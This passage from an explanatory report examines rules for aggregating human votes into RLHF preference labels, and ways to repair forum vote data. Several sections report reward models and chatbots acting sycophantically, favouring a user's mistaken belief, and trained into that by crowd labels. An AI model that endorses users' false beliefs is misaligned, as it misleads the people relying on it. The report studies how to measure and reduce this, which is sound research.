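A mistake in human votes matters more if it recurs across questions as well as across voters. The belief that Toronto is further north than Venice is a shared error, but it concerns only one pair of cities. In a large batch of varied questions, it would probably have little effect on the model, unless training returned to the same question many times. By contrast, voters on Stack Overflow rewarded nearly the same code for accepting any security certificate under many questions. A preference for confident answers or optimistic share tips could recur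 across even more questions.

This also limits the worked example at the start of the section, where the rise from 50% to 88% assumes that training can adjust the answer to each question separately. If a mistake is isolated, the other questions in the batch will usually have more influence on the answer, and the figure could rise much less or even fall. The formula is a better guide when many questions share the same mistake, because their updates reinforce each other.

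## Which aggregation rules can recover a correct minority answer?

Training can magnify the mistakes that labels share, so it makes sense to correct those mistakes before training, when a developer turns votes into labels. An aggregation rule is any procedure that combines many people's judgments into one answer. It can reliably select an informed minority's answer only if it uses information beyond the vote total.

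| Rule | What it needs besides the total | Can it overturn a wrong majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular answer | Each voter's prediction of how others will vote | Yes, if the predictions are good |
| Dawid–Skene weighting | Each voter's answers to many questions | Yes, if voters make their mistakes independently |
| Weighting by track record | Questions with known answers | Yes, if the record covers the same kind of mistake |
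| Peer-prediction payments | Money, and predictions or overlapping answers | Not on their own |
| Bridging | Each voter's past ratings | It can block an answer that only one side believes |
| Borda count, maximal lotteries | Rankings, or votes on every pair of options | Only by accident |

### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the best-known rule for recovering a correct minority answer in 2017. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and historically important, but the capital is Harrisburg.

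Suppose 65% of people say "yes", and they expect 78% of others to say the same. The people who say "no", many of whom know about Harrisburg, still expect 70% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is therefore about 75%, which leaves about 25% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 35% of the votes, more than predicted, the rule chooses "no".

Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 65% do because some have learned about Harrisburg. Voters have a rough sense of both figures but don't know which situation they are in, so each predicts something between 65% and 90%. The average prediction is therefore above the actual 65%, and the rule picks "no" because "yes" got fewer votes than predicted. If Philadelphia were the capital, the actual share would be 90%, the average prediction would be lower, and the rule would pick "yes". The person running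 the vote doesn't need to know either figure in advance.

Votes and confidence ratings alone can't always identify the right answer, even if every voter reasons perfectly. McCoy constructs two questions on which two thirds of people vote "yes" with 67% confidence and one third vote "no" with 83% confidence. The right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so a rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. Voters' predictions of how others will vote do differ between the questions. The probabilities in his example imply an average predicted "yes" share of about 81% for the first question, above the actual 67%, and about 42% for the second, below it.

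The proof assumes a very large crowd of honest voters who know how people would vote in each situation and draw the right conclusions from it. The rule still works despite some lapses, such as when people predict the vote that would occur if their own answer were right. Having three or more options complicates the rule, because several answers can get more votes than predicted. Voters then have to predict a share for every option, and the rule has to compare the predictions of people who chose different answers.

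The team tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers. These covered state capitals, general knowledge, whether skin lesions were malignant (judged by dermatologists) and whether artworks had sold for more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 210 questions with confidence ratings, it made 21.1% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting according to the thesis, or 24.2% fewer according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

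The art questions show how a panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its average member. Most art is cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the higher price range, but the majority vote had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to put a work in the higher range.

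The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. People predicted a nearly even split for 81% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. If everyone predicts 50/50, the rule returns the majority's answer, as the economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. This could be a serious problem with preference pairs, because someone comparing two new chatbot answers may have no idea how other people would vote.

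The rule can also promote a false belief that is slightly more common than people think. If 5% of voters believe the moon landings were faked and the average prediction is 3% (invented figures again), the rule selects "faked". The proof excludes this case because it assumes that voters know how common such a belief would be. The rule makes sense only for questions with a right answer. If people vote on which of two jokes is funnier, it picks the one whose appeal they underestimate, even though that doesn't make the joke the better choice.

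Forums, Arena and chat products don't ask voters for predictions, so developers can't apply the rule to the votes they already have. They would have to add a question asking for predictions, and ideally change the existing one from "Which do you prefer?" to "Which is correct?"

### Rankings, and language models as voters

Developers often want to rank several answers. Four answers have 24 possible orders, too many for anyone to predict what percentage of voters will choose each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks a ranking into pairs and applies the rule to each pair. It also asks voters for a simpler prediction, such as which order will be the most common, and uses two adjustable constants to convert it into percentages.

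Hosseini and colleagues recruited 720 online workers to compare sets of four countries by population, films by earnings, or paintings by price. Individual votes for the top item were wrong about 75% of the time, no better than guessing. Combining votes with predictions did much better. When people gave full rankings for both, the rule beat six standard voting methods at picking the top country or film, even though those methods used three times as many votes. It also recovered full rankings better in all three subjects. Asking for a more detailed prediction helped more than asking for a more detailed vote.

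The rule had some help because the team set its two constants using 15 questions with known answers, while the standard methods had no access to answers. The team reserved the other 45 questions for testing, but a footnote suggests that the reported errors cover all 60.

The surprisingly popular rule has done worse when the voters are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the models' predictions from how often the models had agreed on other questions, rather than asking for them. In a simulation with four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting was right on 85.1% of two-option questions, the surprisingly popular rule on 79.9%, and a reversed version of the rule on 90.5%.

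In a smaller example, two voters are always right and two guess. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The two reliable voters always agree, so their votes are easy to predict. The surprisingly popular rule gives predictable votes less weight and picks the wrong answer, while the reversed rule gives them more weight and picks the right one.

This isn't evidence against using the original rule with people. The predictions in the study are based on how the models usually agree, not on the question being asked. A person who knows the answer is Harrisburg can also know that many people get the question wrong.

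Ai and colleagues also tested their methods on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. A majority vote of four models matched its labels 72.2% of the time, the reversed rule 73.3%, and a vote weighted by each model's estimated accuracy 73.7%. GPT-4 supplied those labels, so the test measures agreement with another AI model. A harder test used 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of them and the weighted vote on 24.8%.

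### Weighting voters by how often they agree

An older method also gives extra credit to people who tend to agree with others. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed it in 1979 for working out patients' true answers from conflicting records, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. The method needs to know who gave which answer, and each voter must have answered many questions. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the two steps that a computer alternates between:

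1. Estimate the right answer to each question, giving more weight to voters who seem reliable.
2. Estimate each voter's reliability from how well their votes match those answers.

Dawid–Skene usually starts from the majority's answers and updates its estimates until they settle. It works well when unreliable annotators make unrelated mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators labelling products, with three labels per item. Dawid–Skene scored 0.887 and majority voting 0.854. When annotators missed true matches more often than they reported false ones, the gap widened, with scores of 0.881 and 0.794, because Dawid–Skene estimates the two error rates separately.

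Dawid–Skene can misjudge who is most accurate when voters share a misconception. Suppose ten people answer 100 two-option questions. All ten get the same 80 right. On the other 20, seven people share a misconception and choose the wrong answer, while three choose the right one. The majority is wrong on those 20, so when Dawid–Skene compares each person's answers with the majority's, it rates the seven as 100% accurate and the three as 80% accurate, when their true accuracies are 80% and 100%.

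The standard weight for a voter with accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)). The table shows how this weighting affects one of the 20 misleading questions. It uses 99% for a perfect record because 100% would give infinite weight.

| How voters are weighted | Each of the seven | Each of the three | Total for the wrong answer | Total for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
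| Estimated from agreement | 4.60 | 1.39 | 32.2 | 4.2 |
| Checked against the true answers | 1.39 | 4.60 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

Dawid–Skene cuts the correct answer's share of the vote from 30% to about 11%. Repeating its two steps, estimating the answers and estimating each person's accuracy, doesn't help because the estimates are already consistent with each other. The correct answer also fits the votes less well, since it requires seven people to have made mistakes instead of three.

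The method fails here even though the ten people are right 86% of the time on average. *Snorkel* (2017) gives a mathematical guarantee for this kind of weighting that requires average accuracy above one half, which these voters easily exceed. But the guarantee also requires voters to make their mistakes independently, and the seven make theirs together.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes workers who are experts on different subjects, with one group knowledgeable about one type of item and ignorant about the other, and a second group the reverse. Dawid–Skene gives each worker a single reliability across both types, and in this case its errors shrink much more slowly than majority voting's as the number of items grows.

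Panels of AI judges, which developers can use to label answers more cheaply, also make mistakes together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for correlated votes, the ten are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three AI judges matched a fourth judge's wrong answer on 82 of 84 questions that the fourth had got wrong with high confidence.

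Dawid–Skene makes little difference to such panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid–Skene's accuracy on four datasets ranged from 1.3 points below majority voting to 0.8 points above. On 51 questions in one dataset, all nine judges were wrong, so reweighting their votes could not have produced the right answer. Some of these questions may not have a clear answer, since fewer than half of the human annotators agreed on any one answer for 22 of them.

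### Agreement-based weights for preference votes

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a close relative of Dawid–Skene to preference pairs. The method calculates how the choices of each pair of voters vary together and gives more weight to voters whose choices follow the crowd's main pattern. Simulated voters chose between two clips of a simulated robot moving. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, roughly the range an earlier study found in people.

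The team created random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 voters, 100 of each size. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote in about 90% of them, usually by no more than four percentage points. The improvement was larger when some voters were much more accurate than others. For a crowd where the gain was about four points, robots trained on the weighted votes also performed better on all three tasks.

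These results don't show that the method can recover a correct minority answer, because Chhan and colleagues assume that most voters share the right idea of good behaviour. In another of their experiments, eleven simulated voters wanted the robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights separated at around zero. When a voter's weight is negative, a vote for one clip counts as evidence for the other. This suggests that if only the four had known the right answer, the method would have ignored their votes or counted them as evidence against that answer.

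The method can still help find a group that disagrees. In a crowd of 150, the team identified the minority from its votes and recovered its preferences with about 1% error. A developer could then ask an expert to judge the questions where the two groups differ. The method requires everyone to vote on every pair, and the team notes that public preference datasets typically don't record who cast each vote.

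Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless voters among chatbot users, who rarely judge the same pair of answers. Each user chooses between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. The probability of choosing the stronger model's answer is 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2), where p is the share of the whole population that would choose it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 70%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model's answer 70% of the time and a completely careless one 50% of the time.

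Keeping only attentive users removes random clicks, but the method defines a perfect voter as someone who votes like the population. If the stronger model often gives a popular wrong answer, a user who keeps rejecting it will look careless.

Another possible test is whether an annotator answers consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because a person with a firm misconception can also answer consistently.

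### Using a known track record

In the ten-person example, the right answer wins once the developer knows each person's true accuracy. The three informed voters, who are 99% accurate, then have a combined weight of 13.8 against 9.7 for the other seven. If they were 95% accurate, they would narrowly lose, by 8.8 to 9.7.

With the same weights, two people who are right 60% of the time also can't outvote one who is right 90% of the time. The better voter has a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so six of them would have to agree to outvote that person. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule does better if voters' errors are independent and their accuracies are known. But the gain over following the best voter can be small. In their simulation with four voters, voting with the ideal weights was right 91.4% of the time, and the best voter was right 90.3% of the time.

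A developer can estimate people's accuracy by mixing questions with known answers, often called golden questions, into the ordinary ones. If a fifth of the questions are misleading, as in the ten-person example, 50 golden questions would include about ten misleading ones. The seven people with the misconception would get about ten wrong and the other three would get none wrong, so the difference would be easy to see. Golden questions that cover only easy facts would identify careless people but not those with the misconception.

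General ability is a poor predictor of who will make a specific mistake. Koriat's best students were as badly misled as the rest, and a third of the answers by Stack Overflow's most trusted users were insecure. A developer who wants better labels for security questions should therefore test people on security, preferably on the flaws that popular answers contain. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to estimate their accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose the voting method before applying it to new data.

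Golden questions suit paid annotators better than the public. Cai and Li point out that a chatbot company can't choose what its users ask. Forum voters are even harder to test, because they choose which threads to read and have no reason to answer test questions.

### Paying people for honest answers

When nobody can check the answers, peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version would pay two people whenever they agree. This is risky if most people are wrong, because someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania would earn more by answering Philadelphia.

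Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a forerunner of the surprisingly popular rule, avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Part of the payment is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" earns ln(0.35/0.25), or about 0.34, and "yes" earns ln(0.65/0.75), or about −0.14. (The full version uses a geometric average of the predictions, and also pays people for predicting well.)

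The payment can remove a reason to lie or to click at random, but a person who sincerely believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will still say so. The best-known field test concerns honesty. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists in 2012, and found that more of them admitted to questionable research practices when the truth serum determined a donation to charity. This is good evidence that the payments can make people more candid, but it isn't much evidence about whether they make mistaken people more accurate.

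Payments for effort have a similar limit. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment on a scale from 0, where labels are random, to 1, where they follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true scores. Paying for good results on golden questions should help if the problem is low effort, but the model doesn't include annotators who work hard and are still wrong.

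### Requiring agreement between opponents

Bridging rules favour answers that people approve even though they usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. The system predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

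Here μ is the overall average and i_user reflects how generous the rater is. The two f values are positions on a scale of opinion, which the system estimates from who agrees with whom. If the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their f values is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_note, is the approval that shared opinions don't explain. X shows a note publicly if i_note is high enough.

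Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. One note is helpful to 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, so 74% of all raters find it helpful. A second note is helpful to 65% of each group. The first note wins a simple vote, but the second wins under bridging.

Bridging therefore protects against a mistake that only one side makes. The correct answer may not pass either, because the larger group may reject it just as firmly. Bridging also doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides make. Whatever their political views, people may think that Philadelphia is a state capital, and programmers may like code that only makes an error message disappear.

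The notes that X shows seem to be accurate. In a 2024 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked about 200 notes on COVID-19 vaccination and judged roughly 97% of them entirely accurate. Bridging should help with a subject like vaccination, which divides opinion. But the figure covers only notes that passed, and their accuracy may be partly due to the volunteers who wrote them. A test of the rule would compare the accuracy of notes that passed with that of notes that won a simple majority.

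### Rules for conflicting values

Some researchers want to replace the Bradley–Terry model in RLHF with rules from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Most of these proposals are designed for people who want different things. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, gives each annotator a personal reward function, with no separate true answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples of what a population prefers. In both models, a label is wrong only if it misreports someone's preference.

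The Borda count gives points for each position in a ranking. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Suppose seven voters rank a wrong answer first, a vague one second and the right one last, while three voters rank them in the opposite order. The wrong answer gets 14 points, the vague one 10 and the right one 6. The Borda count sometimes picks an option that most voters did not put first, because second choices also earn points, but this can help a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

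A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that its choice has at least an even chance of beating any other option. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this helps when preferences form a cycle. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the lottery chooses each a third of the time. But if one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, so it chooses the wrong answer in the example with seven misled voters.

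Khalaf and colleagues developed a version that protects smaller groups by maximising the result for the worst-off group. If it treated the seven misled voters and the three informed ones as two groups with opposite preferences, it would give each answer half the time. This might be a fair compromise between two tastes in writing style, but a user who asks how to check a website's identity would get insecure code half the time.

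Other proposals start from axioms, conditions that a fair rule should meet. One common axiom, clone invariance, requires that adding near-copies of an option not affect how the other options fare. This would stop a company from gaining an advantage by entering many similar chatbots on a leaderboard. Another, unanimity, requires the rule to prefer one answer to another whenever everyone does, so a rule that meets it has to repeat any mistake that everyone shares.

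With only two answers, as in a preference pair, the Borda count and the maximal lottery both follow the majority. They can still be the right choice for questions about values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about a fact from those who have authority to decide because they represent the people the system will affect. A developer seeking evidence should choose people who know the subject, but annotators with authority need to be a representative sample, and the developer should respect disagreement among them rather than remove it as error.

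Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and using the method that suits each one. For example, if two answers discuss whether to invest savings or pay off a credit card first, a developer could ask people with a good record on personal finance whether either answer contains a mistake, and ask a representative group which one explains the choice more clearly. A single vote on "the better answer" mixes the two judgments, and no aggregation rule can fully separate them afterwards.

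## What can be done when only the vote totals are left?

A developer who has a forum dataset can't go back and test its voters or ask them to predict one another's answers. SHP, for example, gives each comment's text, final score and posting time, but not who voted for it. The developer can still drop some pairs, adjust the scores, change labels, add new pairs or alter the reward. Most of these repairs deal with random error or a taste for a certain style, but correcting a false belief that most voters shared requires knowledge that the votes don't contain.

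### Keeping only the clear wins

The simplest fix is to drop comparisons where the vote was close, as the Stanford team suggested for SHP. Different voters could easily have reversed a 51/49 split but probably not a 90/10 one, so this filter is good at removing random error. But it keeps any wrong answer that won by a wide margin.

Suppose 1,000 pairs get ten votes each (all figures are invented). On 800 ordinary pairs, each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer. On the other 200, a shared misconception lowers the chance to 20%. The table shows the labels a developer could expect.

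| Pairs kept | Right labels | Wrong labels on ordinary pairs | Wrong labels on misleading pairs | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except ties | 508 | 133 | 193 | 39% |
| Winner has at least 8 of 10 votes | 134 | 10 | 136 | 52% |

The filter removes more than 90% of the mistakes on ordinary pairs but only 30% of those on misleading ones, and most of the remaining labels are wrong. This happens because the misconception produces larger majorities than good judgment does. If voters were right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs, about 20% of the labels would be wrong with or without the filter. If the misconception produced only narrow majorities, the filter would help. On Stack Overflow, a few insecure answers have very high scores, and a filter on vote margins would tend to keep them.

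Many datasets have one label per pair and no margin. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) filter by reward difference instead. They train a reward model on all the data, calculate the gap between its two scores for each pair, and train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with three small language models. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those annotators had chosen.

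Llama-2-7B's answers won 80% of these comparisons after training on all the data and 90% after training on only the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps. The best random sample gave 80%. The other two models gained about 5 and 11 points over training on all the data. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they probably overstate the gains a little, but the random-sample results were selected the same way and were still lower.

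Lin and colleagues also tested the filtered reward models for sycophancy and other unwanted tendencies. The results fluctuated a good deal, but the overall level stayed about the same or fell slightly. One would expect this if sycophancy is a consistent preference in the labels, since a filter for consistency would not target it. The method is also circular, because the first reward model learned from the same labels. If those labels regularly favour a mistake, pairs containing it will tend to have large gaps and be kept.

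A separate reward model can flag labels that look doubtful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied one to several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and found a noticeable number of pairs where the model scored the rejected answer higher. These pairs are worth having an expert check. Reversing them automatically would be risky, because a label that records a correct minority view looks the same as a labeling mistake. And if the reward model has learned the same misconception as the crowd, it will also score the wrong answers higher and won't flag those labels.

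### Correcting for position, length and style

Some votes reflect where an answer stood on the page or how many votes it already had. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimate how people would have voted without these influences. Their formula for the probability that a vote is an upvote is:

P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + a × S + b × L + c / (1 + D))))

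Here S summarises how positive the earlier votes were, L is the answer's relative length, and D is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The method estimates a, b, c and the answer's quality, q, from the sequence of votes. In one of the team's examples, two answers each receive three upvotes, but one is always listed second. Votes are harder to earn lower on the page, so that answer's estimated quality is slightly higher, at 0.486 compared with 0.466.

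The team applied the method to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. In about 81% of them, the adjusted ranking matched GPT-4o's helpfulness grades more closely than the ranking by vote score did, but the match was still poor. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's grades rose from 0.08 to 0.26, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-4o read users' comments before grading, so its grades were not independent of the crowd.

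The method requires the order in which votes arrived, which final scores don't show. SHP's timing rule is a much cruder substitute. Even with a full history, q only measures what readers would think of an answer if it had a fair chance of being seen. Readers who believe a false claim at the top of the page will probably believe it further down.

Developers can correct a preference for length or tone without any vote history. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, averaged these lists for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

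h_new = h − (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the list extends in the direction p, so after the subtraction the score no longer depends on p · h.

The team tested five reward models on school mathematics. The oldest favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones were worse at choosing the correct answer when it was wordy, because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for length. Removing the direction narrowed the gap for both the oldest model and the newer ones, and average accuracy on the general test RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

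The same technique reduced the reward models' penalty for admitting doubt. Before that, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer had lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The technique is therefore useful where forum voters reward confidence for its own sake.

Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on its content, and the models seem to represent agreement together with information they need to judge answers.

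*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two older, simpler corrections for length improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter, but often reduced it where the better answer was longer. That would make them a poor fit for security advice, where the safe solution often takes more explaining.

Another approach is to train the reward model further on rewritten answers that differ mainly in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that this lowered a measure of reward models' bias towards jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% found in people, while performance on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. The method aims to match the human figure, so it removes the bias that the reward model added but keeps whatever bias the voters had.

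None of these adjustments removes the effect of a false belief. Suppose two answers about canning green beans are equally long, equally confident and next to each other. One recommends boiling water and the other a pressure canner. If voters prefer the first because they think boiling is enough, adjusting for position, length and tone leaves the whole gap in the scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found something similar with stereotypes. When the researchers compared stereotyped sentences with others of almost exactly the same length, every reward model they analysed was biased in the same direction as before.

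Style corrections can still help indirectly. If an insecure answer wins only because it is short, removing the reward for brevity removes its advantage.

### Relabelling a harmful pattern

Labels are easier to correct if a developer can find the pairs in which people tend to choose badly. Movva and colleagues found such pairs among Arena votes against refusals and swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples. This raised the reward model's safety score by 37 points without measurably reducing its performance in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions. They did not train a chatbot with this reward model.

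They also recalculated Arena's leaderboard with the swapped labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A single contested preference can evidently affect which model looks best.

A developer could do the same for unqualified financial or personal advice, but this would reduce the number of mistakes only if more than half of the swapped labels had been wrong. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified tone occurs in 12% of the pairs and is associated with winning. Suppose a developer selected the pairs about money or relationships in which the unqualified answer had won. If that answer deserved to lose in 300 of 1,000 such pairs, swapping all the labels would leave 700 wrong instead of 300.

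With refusals, the developer's policy settled which answer should win, and the strongest examples were nearly all alike. Advice without caveats is more mixed. For example, someone who asks whether to pay off a credit card charging 25% interest before buying shares should probably get a plain yes. The feature is therefore better used to find pairs for a qualified person to read.

A financial planner could relabel answers to routine questions about debt and savings. Expertise helps less with share tips, and prices are too noisy to show which answer in a given pair was better. Security experts can relabel code with known flaws.

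For personal advice, clinicians are an obvious choice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) shows that clinicians notice things other people miss. In the study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once as itself, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters checked the replies for several things, including endorsement, which means agreeing with the poster's account of what had caused the problem or with the poster's moral judgment of others.

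A majority of lay raters noticed endorsement only 60% of the time when both clinically trained raters found it. The friend endorsed more than the default model and the therapist endorsed less, but lay raters found them about equally helpful. Votes on these replies would therefore reveal little about which ones merely took the poster's side.

A clinician can tell that a reply endorses the poster but not whether the endorsement was deserved, because the clinician reads the same one-sided post as everyone else. A developer who marked every endorsing reply as the worse one would train the model to doubt people who had accurately described real mistreatment. The label should depend on the facts of the case, or at least on whether the reply took into account that some facts were missing.

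### Adding pairs that voters never judged

If the votes don't teach a reward model to value something, a developer can construct pairs that do. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. They had found that a reward model trained only on upvotes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. They kept the upvote pairs, from about 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, and added five other kinds of pair.

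| Purpose | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Use of evidence | ChatGPT's answer written with relevant sources | ChatGPT's answer written without them |
| Truthfulness | An answer written with sources | A copy with believable false claims put in |
| Quality of evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant passages |
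| Thoroughness | A combination of the two highest-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

In the main test, the reward model had to rank real answers above about 40 answers to related questions. The measure, mean reciprocal rank, is 100 if a right answer always comes first and 50 if the highest-placed right answer always comes second. The smallest version of the model scored 31.2 with upvotes alone, 64.3 with the relevance pairs added, and 64.6 with all five kinds. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from learning to reject off-topic answers.

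In another test, the reward model had to predict which of two answers people preferred. Its accuracy rose from 51.1% with upvotes alone to 58.1% with all five kinds of pair, but always choosing the longer answer gave 56.7%. The truthfulness pairs brought no improvement in either test, but they may still have worked, because neither test checked whether the answers were true.

Two details limit how far the method could correct a crowd's errors. Rosset and colleagues dropped constructed pairs if people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time, which would have removed a true answer that most people reject. The thoroughness pairs also rely on popular answers being good. If the top two answers contain the same mistake, the combined answer will probably contain it too and will still be labeled the best.

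The truthfulness pairs are the most promising for errors that most voters share. A developer could take a correct guide to canning beans, have a language model replace the pressure canner with boiling water, and label the altered copy as worse. The two versions would differ only in the mistake, like the planted pairs that trained reward models to give bold text higher scores, and a small number might be enough. Unlike in that experiment, though, the original votes would still train the model in the opposite direction unless the developer removed them. The developer also has to know about the mistake beforehand.

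Developers still construct pairs to prevent other shortcuts. In ordinary data the better answer usually comes from the stronger model, so a reward model could learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of judging the answer itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on another NVIDIA model, describes a set of 82,000 preference pairs. In some of them, a stronger model wrote the bad answer and a weaker model wrote the good one. One way to get a bad answer from the stronger model was to give it a slightly off-topic version of the question. Such pairs might also weaken the hidden signal that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3's training data, but nobody seems to have tested this.

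### Penalising the mistake in the reward

A developer can also leave the votes alone and correct the reward model's scores during training. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy:

corrected reward = r − λA

Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user's belief is false. Its size is:

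λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)}

The term m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over its other answers, and β is the optimisation pressure. If m₁ is larger than m₀, training without the penalty would make endorsing answers more common, and the penalty is just large enough to prevent that. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. This method changes the trained model less than any other way of keeping sycophancy from growing.

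In the earlier example, 60% of voters prefer a wrong answer, the starting model gives it half the time, and β is 5. The score gap is ln(1.5), so m₁/m₀ is 1.5⁵ and λ is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The penalty exactly cancels the gap, so the trained model gives the wrong answer 50% of the time instead of 88%.

But 50% is no better than before training. A starting model that gave the wrong answer 99% of the time would still do so after training. A larger penalty could lower the rate, and with λ set to 1, the wrong answer in the example would appear only about 5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues agree that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy for anyone who can detect it reliably. Their formula is meant to reduce it with the least effect on everything else.

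The hard part is detection, because someone has to know which users are mistaken and which answers endorse the mistake, including those that do so only by omission. If the detector makes errors, training will also tend to favor answers that endorse the belief without triggering the penalty. One of the detectors the team suggests is a linear probe, which uses a single direction inside a model, much like the method that failed for sycophancy in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Limiting the penalty to false beliefs would protect helpful agreement, but only if the developer can tell which beliefs are false.

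Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so in practice all prompts would have to share one value. That value would hold sycophancy steady on average, but sycophancy would still rise on some prompts and fall on others. According to Shapira and colleagues, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward makes best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own formula, so it's unclear how much better it would be than a simpler penalty.

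The same formula would work for other popular mistakes. For example, we could set A to 1 for code that accepts any identity certificate, a flaw that software could probably detect well. To build a detector for bad relationship advice, people would first have to agree on what counts as bad.

### Replacing the votes

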